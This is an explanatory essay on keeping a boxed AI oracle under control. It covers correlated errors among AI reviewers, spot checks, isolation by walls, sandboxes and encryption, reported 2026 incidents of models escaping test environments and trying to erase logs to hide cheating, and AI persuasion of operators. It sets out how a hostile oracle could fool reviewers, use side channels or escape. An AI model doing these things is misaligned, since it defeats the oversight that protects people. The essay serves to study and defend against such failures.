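Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models each answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options apiece. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

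Models from the same company or with the same design gave matching wrong answers more often. After allowing for these factors, Kim and colleagues still found that the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. The same pattern appeared when 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a job with a résumé.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found, using a different method, that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. They therefore measured how far agreement exceeds what one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy, and counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others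 in its group that came from different developers. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so they do not seem to explain why it was greater among more accurate models.

This similarity affects how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after a correction for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

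Kim and colleagues describe another problem with reviewers weaker than the model they review. A judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own cannot credit a correct answer to a question it gets wrong. Such judges therefore underrated models better than themselves and overrated weaker ones that shared their mistakes. A reviewer like this would reject some of a highly capable oracle's most valuable answers, which would give operators a reason to start overruling it.

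Both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice tests and cover models far less capable than those of late 2026. They show that accuracy and similarity are correlated but don't establish why.

### Correlated mistakes and joint mistakes

More capable reviewers don't necessarily give less protection, even if their mistakes are more correlated, because they can still make mistakes together less often. The following example uses invented numbers and the correlation formula from the calculation of joint failure.

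| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer is wrong | 30% | 10% |
| Correlation between their errors | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Both wrong, if errors were independent | 9% | 1% |
| Both wrong | 13.2% | 5.5% |
| Second is wrong when the first is | 44% | 55% |

The stronger pair is safer on these questions, since both reviewers are wrong less than half as often. Even if the reviewers' errors were perfectly correlated, the pair's joint error rate would rise only to 10%.

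However, the second reviewer catches a smaller share of the first reviewer's mistakes in the stronger pair, 45% compared with 56% in the weaker pair. The product rule also becomes less accurate in relative terms. The true joint error rate is about one and a half times what the rule predicts for the weaker pair and five and a half times for the stronger, although the gap grows only slightly, from 4.2 to 4.5 percentage points.

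The example keeps the questions the same, but developers would probably ask a more capable oracle harder ones. Its reviewers' error rates might then stay level or rise. If correlation rose at the same time, the joint error rate would rise too.

Gorbett and colleagues measured both parts of the calculation on real models. They gave 15 openly available models a set of fixed claims and recorded how often two models accepted the same false claim, which they call false agreement. They also read the models' verdicts with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally instead of its written answer.

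When the written answers were adjusted so that each model answered "true" as often as its probe did, pairs of models both labeled 13.3% of false claims true, on average. Using the probes instead reduced this to 9.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater accuracy. The overlap expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the extra overlap due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

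Developers often try to get independent reviewers by choosing models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so developers would do better to test particular pairs than to assume that models from different companies make different mistakes.

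Disagreement between two probes exposed only about two fifths of the more accurate probe's mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues could find some of the rest without knowing the right answers, by testing opposite claims. A model that accepts both "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. But a model that has the order backwards will accept the first claim and reject the second, so its answers are consistent and the test misses the error. On three of the datasets, contradictions revealed between 5% and 39% of the errors the probes shared.

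Such a check would be useful against an honest but confused oracle. A capable and dishonest one could presumably keep its story straight.

### Panels of AI judges

A developer might add more reviewers in the hope of making checks more reliable. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and the answer most of them gave counted as correct.

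On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others.

A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

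k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The correlation here was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18. As k grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, which means that no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which twelve evaluators with a correlation of 0.9 remove bias only as well as 1.1 independent ones. Their random errors still average out, so the panel becomes more confident while staying almost as biased as one member.

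Majority voting is the wrong rule for an oracle if a single mistaken approval could be disastrous. Operators could instead require every judge to approve. But all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The average judge was wrong about a third of the time, so two independent judges would both be wrong on about 106 items, and three on about 34. Even under the strictest rule, the nine judges would therefore prevent more mistaken approvals than two independent judges but fewer than three.

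Asking the judges to reason step by step made the results slightly worse, and so did keeping only the best judge from each family. Kohli suggests that the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items.

The correlations between pairs of judges can also understate how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of competition mathematics problems. All the models got the same 17 problems wrong, which was 5.2% of the 330 that they all attempted. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With so few problems the true rate is uncertain, but the result is consistent with there being a few problems that every model gets wrong, much as many of the students failed on a few awkward radar inputs.

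Chen also found that the form of the question affects how often all the models are wrong. When they had to answer graduate-level science questions without a list of options, all of them were wrong on 12.7% of the questions. In a multiple-choice test with dozens of models, at least one is likely to pick the right letter by luck, so the multiple-choice studies may understate how often a whole panel would be wrong about an oracle's written answers.

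Agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right. The scores given by the twelve AI judges in *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.61, but the judges could agree this much either because they all recognise good work or because they share the same prejudice. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

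### Whether people would do better

People's errors seem to overlap less than those of current AI models. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models. But the comparison favours people, because they also supplied the answer key. If most of the hundred labellers shared a misconception, it counted as the correct answer, and models that answered correctly were marked wrong.

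A panel that mixes people and AI models might be more independent than either alone, although Kohli leaves this as an open question. But Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like those people make. They also note that some known biases of AI judges, such as a preference for longer answers, sometimes appear in human reviewers too. An oracle that had learned to write long and confident answers could then get high ratings from both the people and the models.

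### An oracle that chooses what its reviewers see

Nearly all of these experiments used questions or claims fixed in advance, with nothing trying to get a false answer approved. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges what another has written. A hostile oracle could make this worse by looking for false answers that its reviewers will accept.

Take the stronger pair from the table, who would both accept a randomly chosen false answer 5.5% of the time. Suppose the oracle can think of K false answers that would serve its purpose and can predict how the reviewers would respond to each. If the reviewers' responses to different answers are independent, the chance that at least one answer would get past both of them is

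1 − (1 − 0.055)ᴷ

The chance that at least one false answer gets past both reviewers is 43% for ten false answers and 94% for fifty. If the reviewers were independent and both accepted only 1% of false answers, the chance would be 10% for ten and 39% for fifty. An AI that searched through enough false answers would still be likely to find one that both accept.

The calculation assumes that the oracle can predict its reviewers perfectly. If it can't predict them at all, searching gives it no advantage and the figure stays at 5.5%. A more capable oracle can probably think of more false answers and predict more accurately which will pass. The average error rate from a fixed test may therefore be a good guide when the oracle is weak or honest, but a very poor one when it is strong and hostile. Operators can make prediction harder by never telling the oracle which answers the reviewers rejected,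 and by not letting it try again. Using a copy of the oracle as a reviewer would make prediction very easy.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a milder kind of search, in which a program generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from J judges. The winning answer is likely to be one that the judges overrate. If each judge's errors have standard deviation σ and the average correlation between judges is ρ, the variance of their average error is

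v = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Under an assumption that very large errors are rare, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

√(2v log K)

apart from any constant generosity that applies to all answers to the question. With a single judge and 32 answers, this limit is about 2.6σ. Eight judges with uncorrelated errors would reduce it to 0.9σ, but with a correlation of 0.5 they reduce it only to 2.0σ. The limit grows slowly with the size of the search, and going from 32 answers to 1,000 raises it by about 41%. It does not apply, though, to an oracle that deliberately writes answers to exploit a known weakness, unless the assumption about errors still holds for those answers.

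Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect the shared part of the error from the scores alone. If every judge gives one extra point to answers that sound confident, the scores are the same as they would be if confident answers really were one point better. Separating the two cases requires outside evidence of quality, because adding judges with the same bias or studying their disagreements cannot do it.

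In one experiment, judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The small model that wrote the answers was usually wrong, but 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer in the set. A panel of five judges picked a correct answer for 12 problems, and the single judge that had done best beforehand did so for 9. That difference could easily be chance, although the panel beat the average single judge by a somewhat clearer margin. The panel still failed to pick a correct answer for most of the 44 problems that had one, even though nothing was trying to mislead it.

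### Random spot checks

Among the methods that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed in 2012 were random spot checks and comparing several oracles. A spot check gives a few answers a thorough investigation instead of giving every answer a quick review. Suppose people investigate a random fraction f of the answers, and an investigation exposes a harmful answer with probability c. The chance that they expose at least one of d harmful answers is

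1 − (1 − fc)ᵈ

Spot checks are much more likely to expose repeated deception than a single decisive lie. If people investigate one answer in twenty and the investigations never miss anything, they have a 5% chance of exposing an oracle that gives one harmful answer, a 64% chance if it gives twenty, and a 95% chance if it gives sixty.

For the method to work, people must choose which answers to investigate after the oracle has committed to its answers, using a random process that it can neither observe nor influence. If isolation holds, the oracle cannot guess the choice, however capable it is, so f does not depend on capability. But c probably does, since a more capable oracle can write false answers that survive a longer investigation. For some questions, such as how a society will look in fifty years, people may be unable to establish the truth, however much effort they put in.

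People must also finish investigating an answer before they act on it, or they will discover any harm only after it has happened. They could wait only for the answers selected for investigation, but they would then act on the other nineteen in every twenty without investigating them.

If the aim is to deter lies as well as catch them, the AI must have something to lose. Suppose it gains G from a lie that gets through and loses L from one that people catch. Lying pays on average if

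(1 − fc)G > fcL

When fc is 0.05, deterring a lie requires a penalty at least 19 times as large as the gain from it. A lie that permanently freed the AI might be worth more to it than any penalty people could impose.

Spot checks also provide the outside evidence that judges' scores lack. If people investigate 100 randomly chosen answers that the reviewers approved and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of approved answers of that kind are bad. But this result would not rule out an oracle that was saving its one lie for a more important question.

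### Comparing several oracles

The other proposal is to put the same question to several oracles and act only if their answers agree. This relies on the question having one true answer and many false ones. Suppose two oracles are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, on a question with ten possible answers. Both are wrong 4% of the time. If their mistakes are spread evenly over the nine false answers, they give the same false answer only about 0.4% of the time. In the other cases where both are wrong, their answers differ, so the operators can tell that something is wrong.

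This extra protection disappears on a yes-or-no question, because two oracles that are both wrong must give the same answer. A very tight output limit therefore makes comparison less effective. But long answers will hardly ever match word for word, so somebody has to judge whether they mean the same thing.

The matching wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' data show that real mistakes are not spread evenly, but they are not all identical either. Kohli's figures imply that the nine judges gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 items that all of them got wrong. On the other 22, a rule requiring all nine to agree would have stopped people from accepting the panel's answer.

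Comparison works best when the oracles have similar abilities. If one is far more capable than the rest, it will sometimes be the only one that is right, and the rule will discard its answer. Operators who notice this may be tempted to trust the strongest oracle alone, which would remove the check on the most capable system.

Hostile oracles can give the same wrong answer deliberately, not only by accident. Operators must keep them from communicating, but similar oracles, like Christiano's genies, might still each work out what the others would say, and more capable ones would probably do this better. Building them separately and giving them different goals makes it less likely that the same lie will serve all their goals, although one that led to the release of all of them might. The safest questions for this method have many possible answers and no false answer that stands out as useful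 to all the oracles.

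## Isolation of the oracle from the outside world

Random spot checks, comparisons between several oracles, and the box's other safeguards all depend on isolation, because an AI with a side channel can bypass them.

### What isolation must achieve

In a perfectly isolated box, the AI affects the outside world only through its permitted answers. To make this exact, take two computations, x and y, that the AI might carry out. Let a(x) be the answer that x produces, and let o(x) be everything else about the box that anyone or anything outside could detect, such as its heat, its noise and the time at which it replies. Isolation is perfect if, for every x and y,

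a(x) = a(y) implies o(x) = o(y)

In words, computations that lead to the same answer look the same from outside. Computer scientists call a property of this kind noninterference.

No ordinary computer is completely isolated from the outside world. A processor draws more power when it works harder, so two computations that both end in "yes" can produce different readings on the electricity meter. The AI can use that difference as a side channel if it can control its power draw, the change is detectable outside the box, and somebody or something outside responds to it. Builders need to prevent only one of these conditions. They could keep the machine at a constant load, put a generator inside the box, or make sure that nobody reads the meter.

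Noise is a much weaker defence. Suppose the AI sends a stream of on-or-off signals and a receiver misreads a fraction e of them. Each signal can then carry up to

1 + e log₂(e) + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits

If the receiver misreads half the signals, it is only guessing, and the formula gives a capacity of zero. If it misreads 40%, each signal can carry about 0.029 bits. At 1,000 signals a second, that comes to 29 bits a second, none of which count towards the output limit. The receiver has to know the AI's code to use this capacity, so the figure is more worrying if the receiver is another AI than if it is an operator who happens to notice a flickering light.

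People also breach an oracle's isolation when they monitor it. The AI influences the logs that engineers read to see what it has been doing, so the logs are part of o(x) under the definition above. If developers read them freely, they give the AI a second output channel, probably a much wider one than the one they restricted. They can instead treat the logs as further answers and limit them in the same way, or store them and read them only if something goes wrong.

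### Walls, sandboxes and encryption

A physical barrier puts matter or distance between the AI's computer and everything else. Developers leave out the network hardware, line the room with metal to block radio waves, and give the machine its own power supply. Questions and answers can travel along separate optical fibres, each with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so that each fibre carries data in only one direction. People have to trust that the builders followed the plan, that no component contains a hidden radio, that nobody carries in a phone, and that the designers accounted for every relevant physical effect. They don't have to trust any software to maintain the barrier. A more capable AI might exploit an effect that the designers missed, but its added capability doesn't change how well the metal blocks radio waves.

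A software sandbox restricts what a program can do on a machine that also runs other software. In the most common kind, the kernel, the core of the operating system, blocks the program from files and networks outside its own area. In another kind, a program called a hypervisor imitates a whole separate computer. Sandboxes are cheap and quick to rebuild, so developers use them for most tests of AI. Anyone relying on one must trust the kernel or hypervisor, the processor, and whoever configured the sandbox. *Containment Verification* points out that engineers audit the widely used sandboxes but have not formally verified them. It cites a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let a program gain powers it should not have had.

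A cryptographic box encrypts the AI itself using fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The computer scientist Craig Gentry first achieved this in 2009. The host computer runs the encrypted AI on an encrypted question and produces an encrypted answer that it can't read. It performs the same sequence of operations whatever the AI is computing, and the numbers it handles look like noise to anyone without the key. The machine's timing and radio emissions therefore reveal almost nothing about what the AI is computing, which would address most of Bob's worries about the chamber on the Moon. The AI also has little opportunity to attack the operating system, because it can only change the contents of encrypted numbers.

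Running an AI in encrypted form requires people to trust the encryption software and the person who holds the key, and to assume that certain mathematical problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Nobody has proved that they are, so a sufficiently capable AI or human mathematician might break the encryption. The method typically slows a calculation by a factor of thousands or more, which is a serious drawback for a large AI model. It also prevents anyone without the key from monitoring the AI. Somebody must eventually decrypt the answer, which is then as persuasive as it would have been without the encryption.

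The three kinds of barrier rely on different things, so one can still hold if another fails. For example, a kernel flaw that lets the oracle escape its sandbox leaves the walls of the room intact.

### Simple precautions

In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommended simple, inert precautions over elaborate ones, because elaborate ones let the AI use its advantage in intelligence. A metal wall does the same thing whatever the AI does, whereas a program that decides when to cut the power by studying the AI has to interpret behaviour that the AI chooses. A cleverer AI may find a way to behave that the program misinterprets.

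Participants in an online forum debate about boxed AI concluded that a message can corrupt only something that both receives it and does a nontrivial calculation with it. A program that has to interpret the message therefore needs protection from it, while a wire that only copies it to two places does not. One participant proposed placing a simple hardware switch outside the box, after the program that checks the AI's messages, to delete everything but the first bit of that program's output. Even if the AI took over the checking program, it could then send only one bit, though that bit could be a false "yes". The participant argued that an AI able to alter such a simple switch from inside the box could probably also alter the operator's mind directly, and that the discussion is pointless without assuming some limits on the AI's abilities.

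Inert precautions, such as walls and sealed rooms, can't detect their own failures, so a propped-open door or a forgotten cable may go unnoticed. Developers may reasonably want a more intelligent system to monitor the box as well. This monitor does the least harm if it can only stop the AI, because an AI that fools it still faces the same walls. If the monitor can also open the door, an AI that fools it can get out that way.

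### A container proved safe for every action

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney try to build a software container as reliable as a wall. The container sits between an AI agent and its tools. At each step, the agent requests one of a few fixed types of action, and the container decides what happens. They test the idea on PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. One such agent's policy allows it to read files only in one folder, use only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. If the agent requests a file outside that folder, the container must do nothing.

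They state and prove this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier for proofs about programs. The proof represents the AI as a procedure with no code inside, which may return any action of the permitted types. The verifier accepts the proof only if the container enforces the policy for every such action. The proof includes nothing about the AI's training, goals or intelligence, so the container refuses a request for a forbidden file in the same way whether the AI made it by mistake or as part of a clever plan.

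The theorem connects two descriptions of the container: an abstract one that is simple enough to check against the policy, and a concrete one that follows the program's actual steps. It assumes that

- the abstract container obeys the policy on every possible sequence of actions, and
- the two descriptions start in matching states, and every step of the concrete container matches a step of the abstract one, with the same requested action and a corresponding outside effect, so that if the policy allows the abstract step it also allows the concrete one.

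Every step of the concrete container therefore obeys the policy, no matter which AI chooses the actions. The proof is by induction. The two descriptions match at the start, and any step from matching states leads to matching states, so they always match.

This is a result about a description of a program. To apply it to a real machine, one needs the assumption of effect exclusivity, that every outside effect available to the AI passes through the interface in the description. The trusted base consists of

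- the policy, which has to forbid everything that people want to forbid
- the definitions that say which abstract and concrete states and effects match
- effect exclusivity
- the small pieces of code that turn the AI's raw output into an action of a permitted type
- Dafny's verifier, and its compiler, which turns the checked code into a Python program that people can run.

The AI is not on the list, which is the main attraction of the method. But effect exclusivity is a broad requirement. It fails if the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware has an exploitable bug, or if somebody leaves a network connection open to the AI. The description also leaves out timing and side channels. An AI could obey the policy at every step while signalling through the timing of its requests.

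Moon and Varshney argue that the match between the formal description and the running program does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is true of the match itself, since whether the Python runtime has a bug does not depend on which AI runs on it. But a more capable AI is probably more likely to find and use such a bug, as it is with bugs in a proof checker. The proof confines this risk to the parts below it, which people can then work on making smaller. This is easier with an oracle, because it needs no files or tools and its interface could permit only a few answers.

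The policy can also be wrong. AI models wrote most of the formal description, and Moon and Varshney normally hid the program's code while the models wrote the policy, so that the models could not simply describe what the program already did. In a comparison run, the models could see the code of a second agent, which did not fit the policy template, and they left one of the template's fields empty. The safety condition for that field then held automatically because there was nothing to check. Dafny accepted the proof, and three extra tests designed to catch bad specifications did not detect the problem. Moon and Varshney noticed it and propose a further test for it.

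One recommendation is to run the verified container inside an ordinary sandbox, which would limit the damage from bugs that the proof does not cover. This is sensible, but the two protections would usually rely on the same kernel, so an AI that exploited a kernel flaw could escape both at once.

### Open paths and hidden flaws

Isolation can fail because somebody left a path open, or because the AI found a flaw that nobody knew about. As with bugs in a proof checker, let b be the probability of a hidden flaw and h(C) the probability that the AI finds and uses it. Let g be the probability of an open path. If the AI takes any open path, and the two problems arise independently, isolation fails with probability

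p₄(C) = g + (1 − g) × b × h(C)

If g is 0.01 and b is 0.5, isolation fails about 1% of the time against an AI that hardly ever finds flaws, and about 41% of the time against one that finds 80% of them. Almost all the failures in tests with the weaker AI would come from open paths, so developers might conclude that they only needed to be more careful with their settings.

Both kinds of failure happened in 2026. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to leave a test environment, an escape due mainly to the models' skill. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies a misconfiguration as the main cause of three incidents in which Claude models reached real systems. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that a further escape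 in September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, came from what the company called "a gap in our controls over network restrictions".

These systems were agents with tools, not boxed oracles, and for the July tests the companies had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's environment also included a service for fetching software, which an oracle would not need. The incidents show that today's models can find and use hidden flaws in real sandboxes, but not how often a well-built box would fail.

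Anthropic's figures show how misleading such a rate could be. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into real systems. But all six involved a single outside partner's environment and happened because the two companies misunderstood each other about internet access. That mistake meant any run in the affected environments could have gone the same way, and there might have been no incidents without it.

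The companies responded by working on both parts of the formula. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks its partners to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, which should lower g, and to have the model under test look for flaws in the sandbox first, under close supervision, which should lower b. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI replaced live internet access with a stored copy of the web during the training of its most advanced models. This follows the 2012 rule, because a stored copy cannot pass a message to anyone, and no filter has to judge which requests are safe.

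OpenAI then set its strongest models to attack the new defences. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that the company had tried to isolate from one another. Fixing those flaws lowers b for models of similar ability, but flaws that only a more capable model could find would remain. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent such incidents as agents improve.

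### Safeguards on the same machine

A boxed oracle's output limit may be a few lines of code, its verifier a program and its log a file. The cheapest place to put all three is the computer that already runs the AI, even if a diagram of the oracle shows them as separate. An AI that takes control of that computer can send answers of any length, report that a false proof is valid, and delete the record of what it did. Keeping the computer in a sealed room does not prevent this, because the forged answer leaves by the permitted route. This makes isolation the most likely place for a hidden dependence between safeguards.

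In a hypothetical example, an output limit and a verifier each fail 1% of the time for reasons unrelated to the AI's capability, and both also fail if the AI takes over the machine they run on.

| | Weak AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can take over a given machine | 0.1% | 20% |
| Both safeguards fail, on the same machine | 0.11% | 20% |
| Both fail, on separate machines | 0.012% | 4.3% |
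| Both fail, with one on a machine the AI cannot take over | 0.011% | 0.21% |

If the AI could never take over a machine, both safeguards would fail together on one occasion in 10,000, however capable the AI was. On a shared machine, the strong AI defeats both on one occasion in five. A sound proof checker is equally reliable against weak and strong AIs only while the AI cannot alter the checker or its verdict, so running it on the same machine as the AI makes its reliability depend on the AI's capability.

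Moving the safeguards to separate machines cuts the strong AI's chance of getting past them from 20% to 4.3%, if taking over one machine doesn't make taking over the other more likely. That assumption is optimistic. If both machines run the same operating system, a single flaw may open both, which would bring the chance most of the way back to 20%. A shared administrator's password would have much the same effect.

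The last row of the table depends on a machine that the AI cannot take over, and the output limit is the best candidate. A switch that passes one bit at a fixed time can be so simple that it has no software to attack. A verifier cannot be as simple, because it has to read whatever the AI writes.

Some of this dependence was visible in 2026. OpenAI's technical report on the July escape describes many test runs that used the same internal software service with the same credential. Agents in different runs exchanged messages through the service, so the boxes were not isolated from one another even before any agent reached the internet. Developers who compare the answers of several oracles would rely on this separation. OpenAI recommends that "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls protect each security objective, and warns that models may attack the controls themselves. Anthropic admits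 that it had depended mostly on one safeguard, setting up the test environment correctly, so it had little other protection when the setup was wrong.

Some of the models in OpenAI's tests tried to erase or alter records of their own behaviour to hide their cheating from the automated graders. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. Logs can evidently remain intact after a model escapes, although a completely successful attempt to alter them might have gone unobserved.

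But a surviving record helps only if people act on it. On 27 June, eleven days before the July escape began, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. The staff on call traced it to the agents in one of the tests and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

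## Operators who resist persuasion

The warning tool worked, but the operators who read that alert let the run continue. Operators can fail like this out of haste or habit, without anybody trying to influence them. Writers on boxed oracles have worried more about an AI that argues its way out, because an oracle has to communicate with somebody, and the barriers around it don't help if that person releases it.

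### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002 Yudkowsky challenged people who said that no AI could talk them into releasing it. Yudkowsky played a boxed AI, the other person played its "gatekeeper", and they talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. A gatekeeper who held out would receive $10 in the first game, in March, and $20 in the second, in July. Both gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, let the AI out.

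Those games had few rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time, and Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set afterwards. The AI player may lie and may promise anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but must keep talking until the time is up and must decide alone. The AI player chooses the result of any test within the story, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that the AI has produced one. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper willingly releases the AI, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" doesn't count.

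Some of these rules favour the AI, since a real operator could end the conversation or ask a colleague for advice. Others favour the gatekeeper, because accepting a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape doesn't count as a release, and a real AI might have months to persuade its operator, not just an afternoon.

Yudkowsky later played three more games for much larger stakes and won one, bringing his total to three wins in five. He played the AI every time, so the games were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

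The secrecy is a bigger problem, because it prevents anyone from judging whether the winning argument would work outside a game. In the two games of 2002, a gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky gave up only $10 or $20, and may have been glad to publicise a danger they believed in. Yudkowsky kept the argument secret so that sceptics couldn't read it and decide that it would never have worked on them.

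Others have played since. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, and proposes changes to the rules. Forum participants have noted that players mostly publish transcripts of games the gatekeeper won, so the most informative conversations stay private.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. If the reports are honest, they show that a person determined to resist can be persuaded. They provide very little evidence about how often this would happen, and none about whether a more capable AI would succeed more often, since the persuader was always human.

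### How much AI models change opinions

Much better evidence exists on a milder kind of persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that tried to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged nine minutes and covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the groups in percentage points.

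A typical persuasive conversation moved opinions by about nine points. The design allowed the researchers to separate several possible causes.

| Change to the AI | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training, with the same later training | 1.8 points |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, in openly available models | 2.3 points |
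| The same method, in models that companies had already trained extensively | 0.6 points |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, compared with simply "be persuasive" | 2.3 points |
| Information about the person | 0.4 points |

The effect of model size is clearest when every model has the same later training. Among models that companies had trained differently, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable effect of size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, slightly more than the study's trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

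To make a model more persuasive, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. The persuading model then wrote several drafts and sent the one predicted to have the largest effect. This raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about six points to nine, matching a much larger model. Having a model imitate successful conversations made almost no difference.

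The amount of information was the most consistent factor in persuasion. Each additional factual claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between all the versions tested. Accuracy often fell, however. When a later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims seem more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason the model was persuasive.

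### AI models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI's persuasiveness with that of ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies and were paid to research them for about eight hours, but AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the average for AI.

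The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI that had beaten them. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The AI normally answered within a second in nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to roughly match the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

For a boxed oracle, this means a tight output limit also helps the operator resist persuasion. The limit removes an AI's advantage over a human persuader, but the slowed AI still moved opinions by about ten points. Lifting the limit therefore also makes the operator easier to persuade.

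The people being persuaded were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. But in a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

Nobody in these experiments had an operator's job, which is to refuse. The people being persuaded were strangers with no training and no rule to follow, and they lost nothing by moving a slider. They also didn't know whether they were talking to an AI, although earlier research cited in the 2026 study found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

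Real actions are closer to what an operator would have to do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points in another.

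The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Of the eight strategies compared, filling the conversation with facts was the most effective at changing opinions and the least effective at getting signatures. Researchers therefore can't use an AI's effect on opinions to measure its power to make people act.

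The effect on signatures also came mainly from people who already supported the cause. This is worrying for a box, because an operator who has long thought the output limit excessive already agrees with the AI and needs only encouragement to act. An operator who firmly believes in the rules may be fairly safe. Still, breaking a serious rule is a much bigger step than signing a petition, since the operator could lose their job or do enormous harm.

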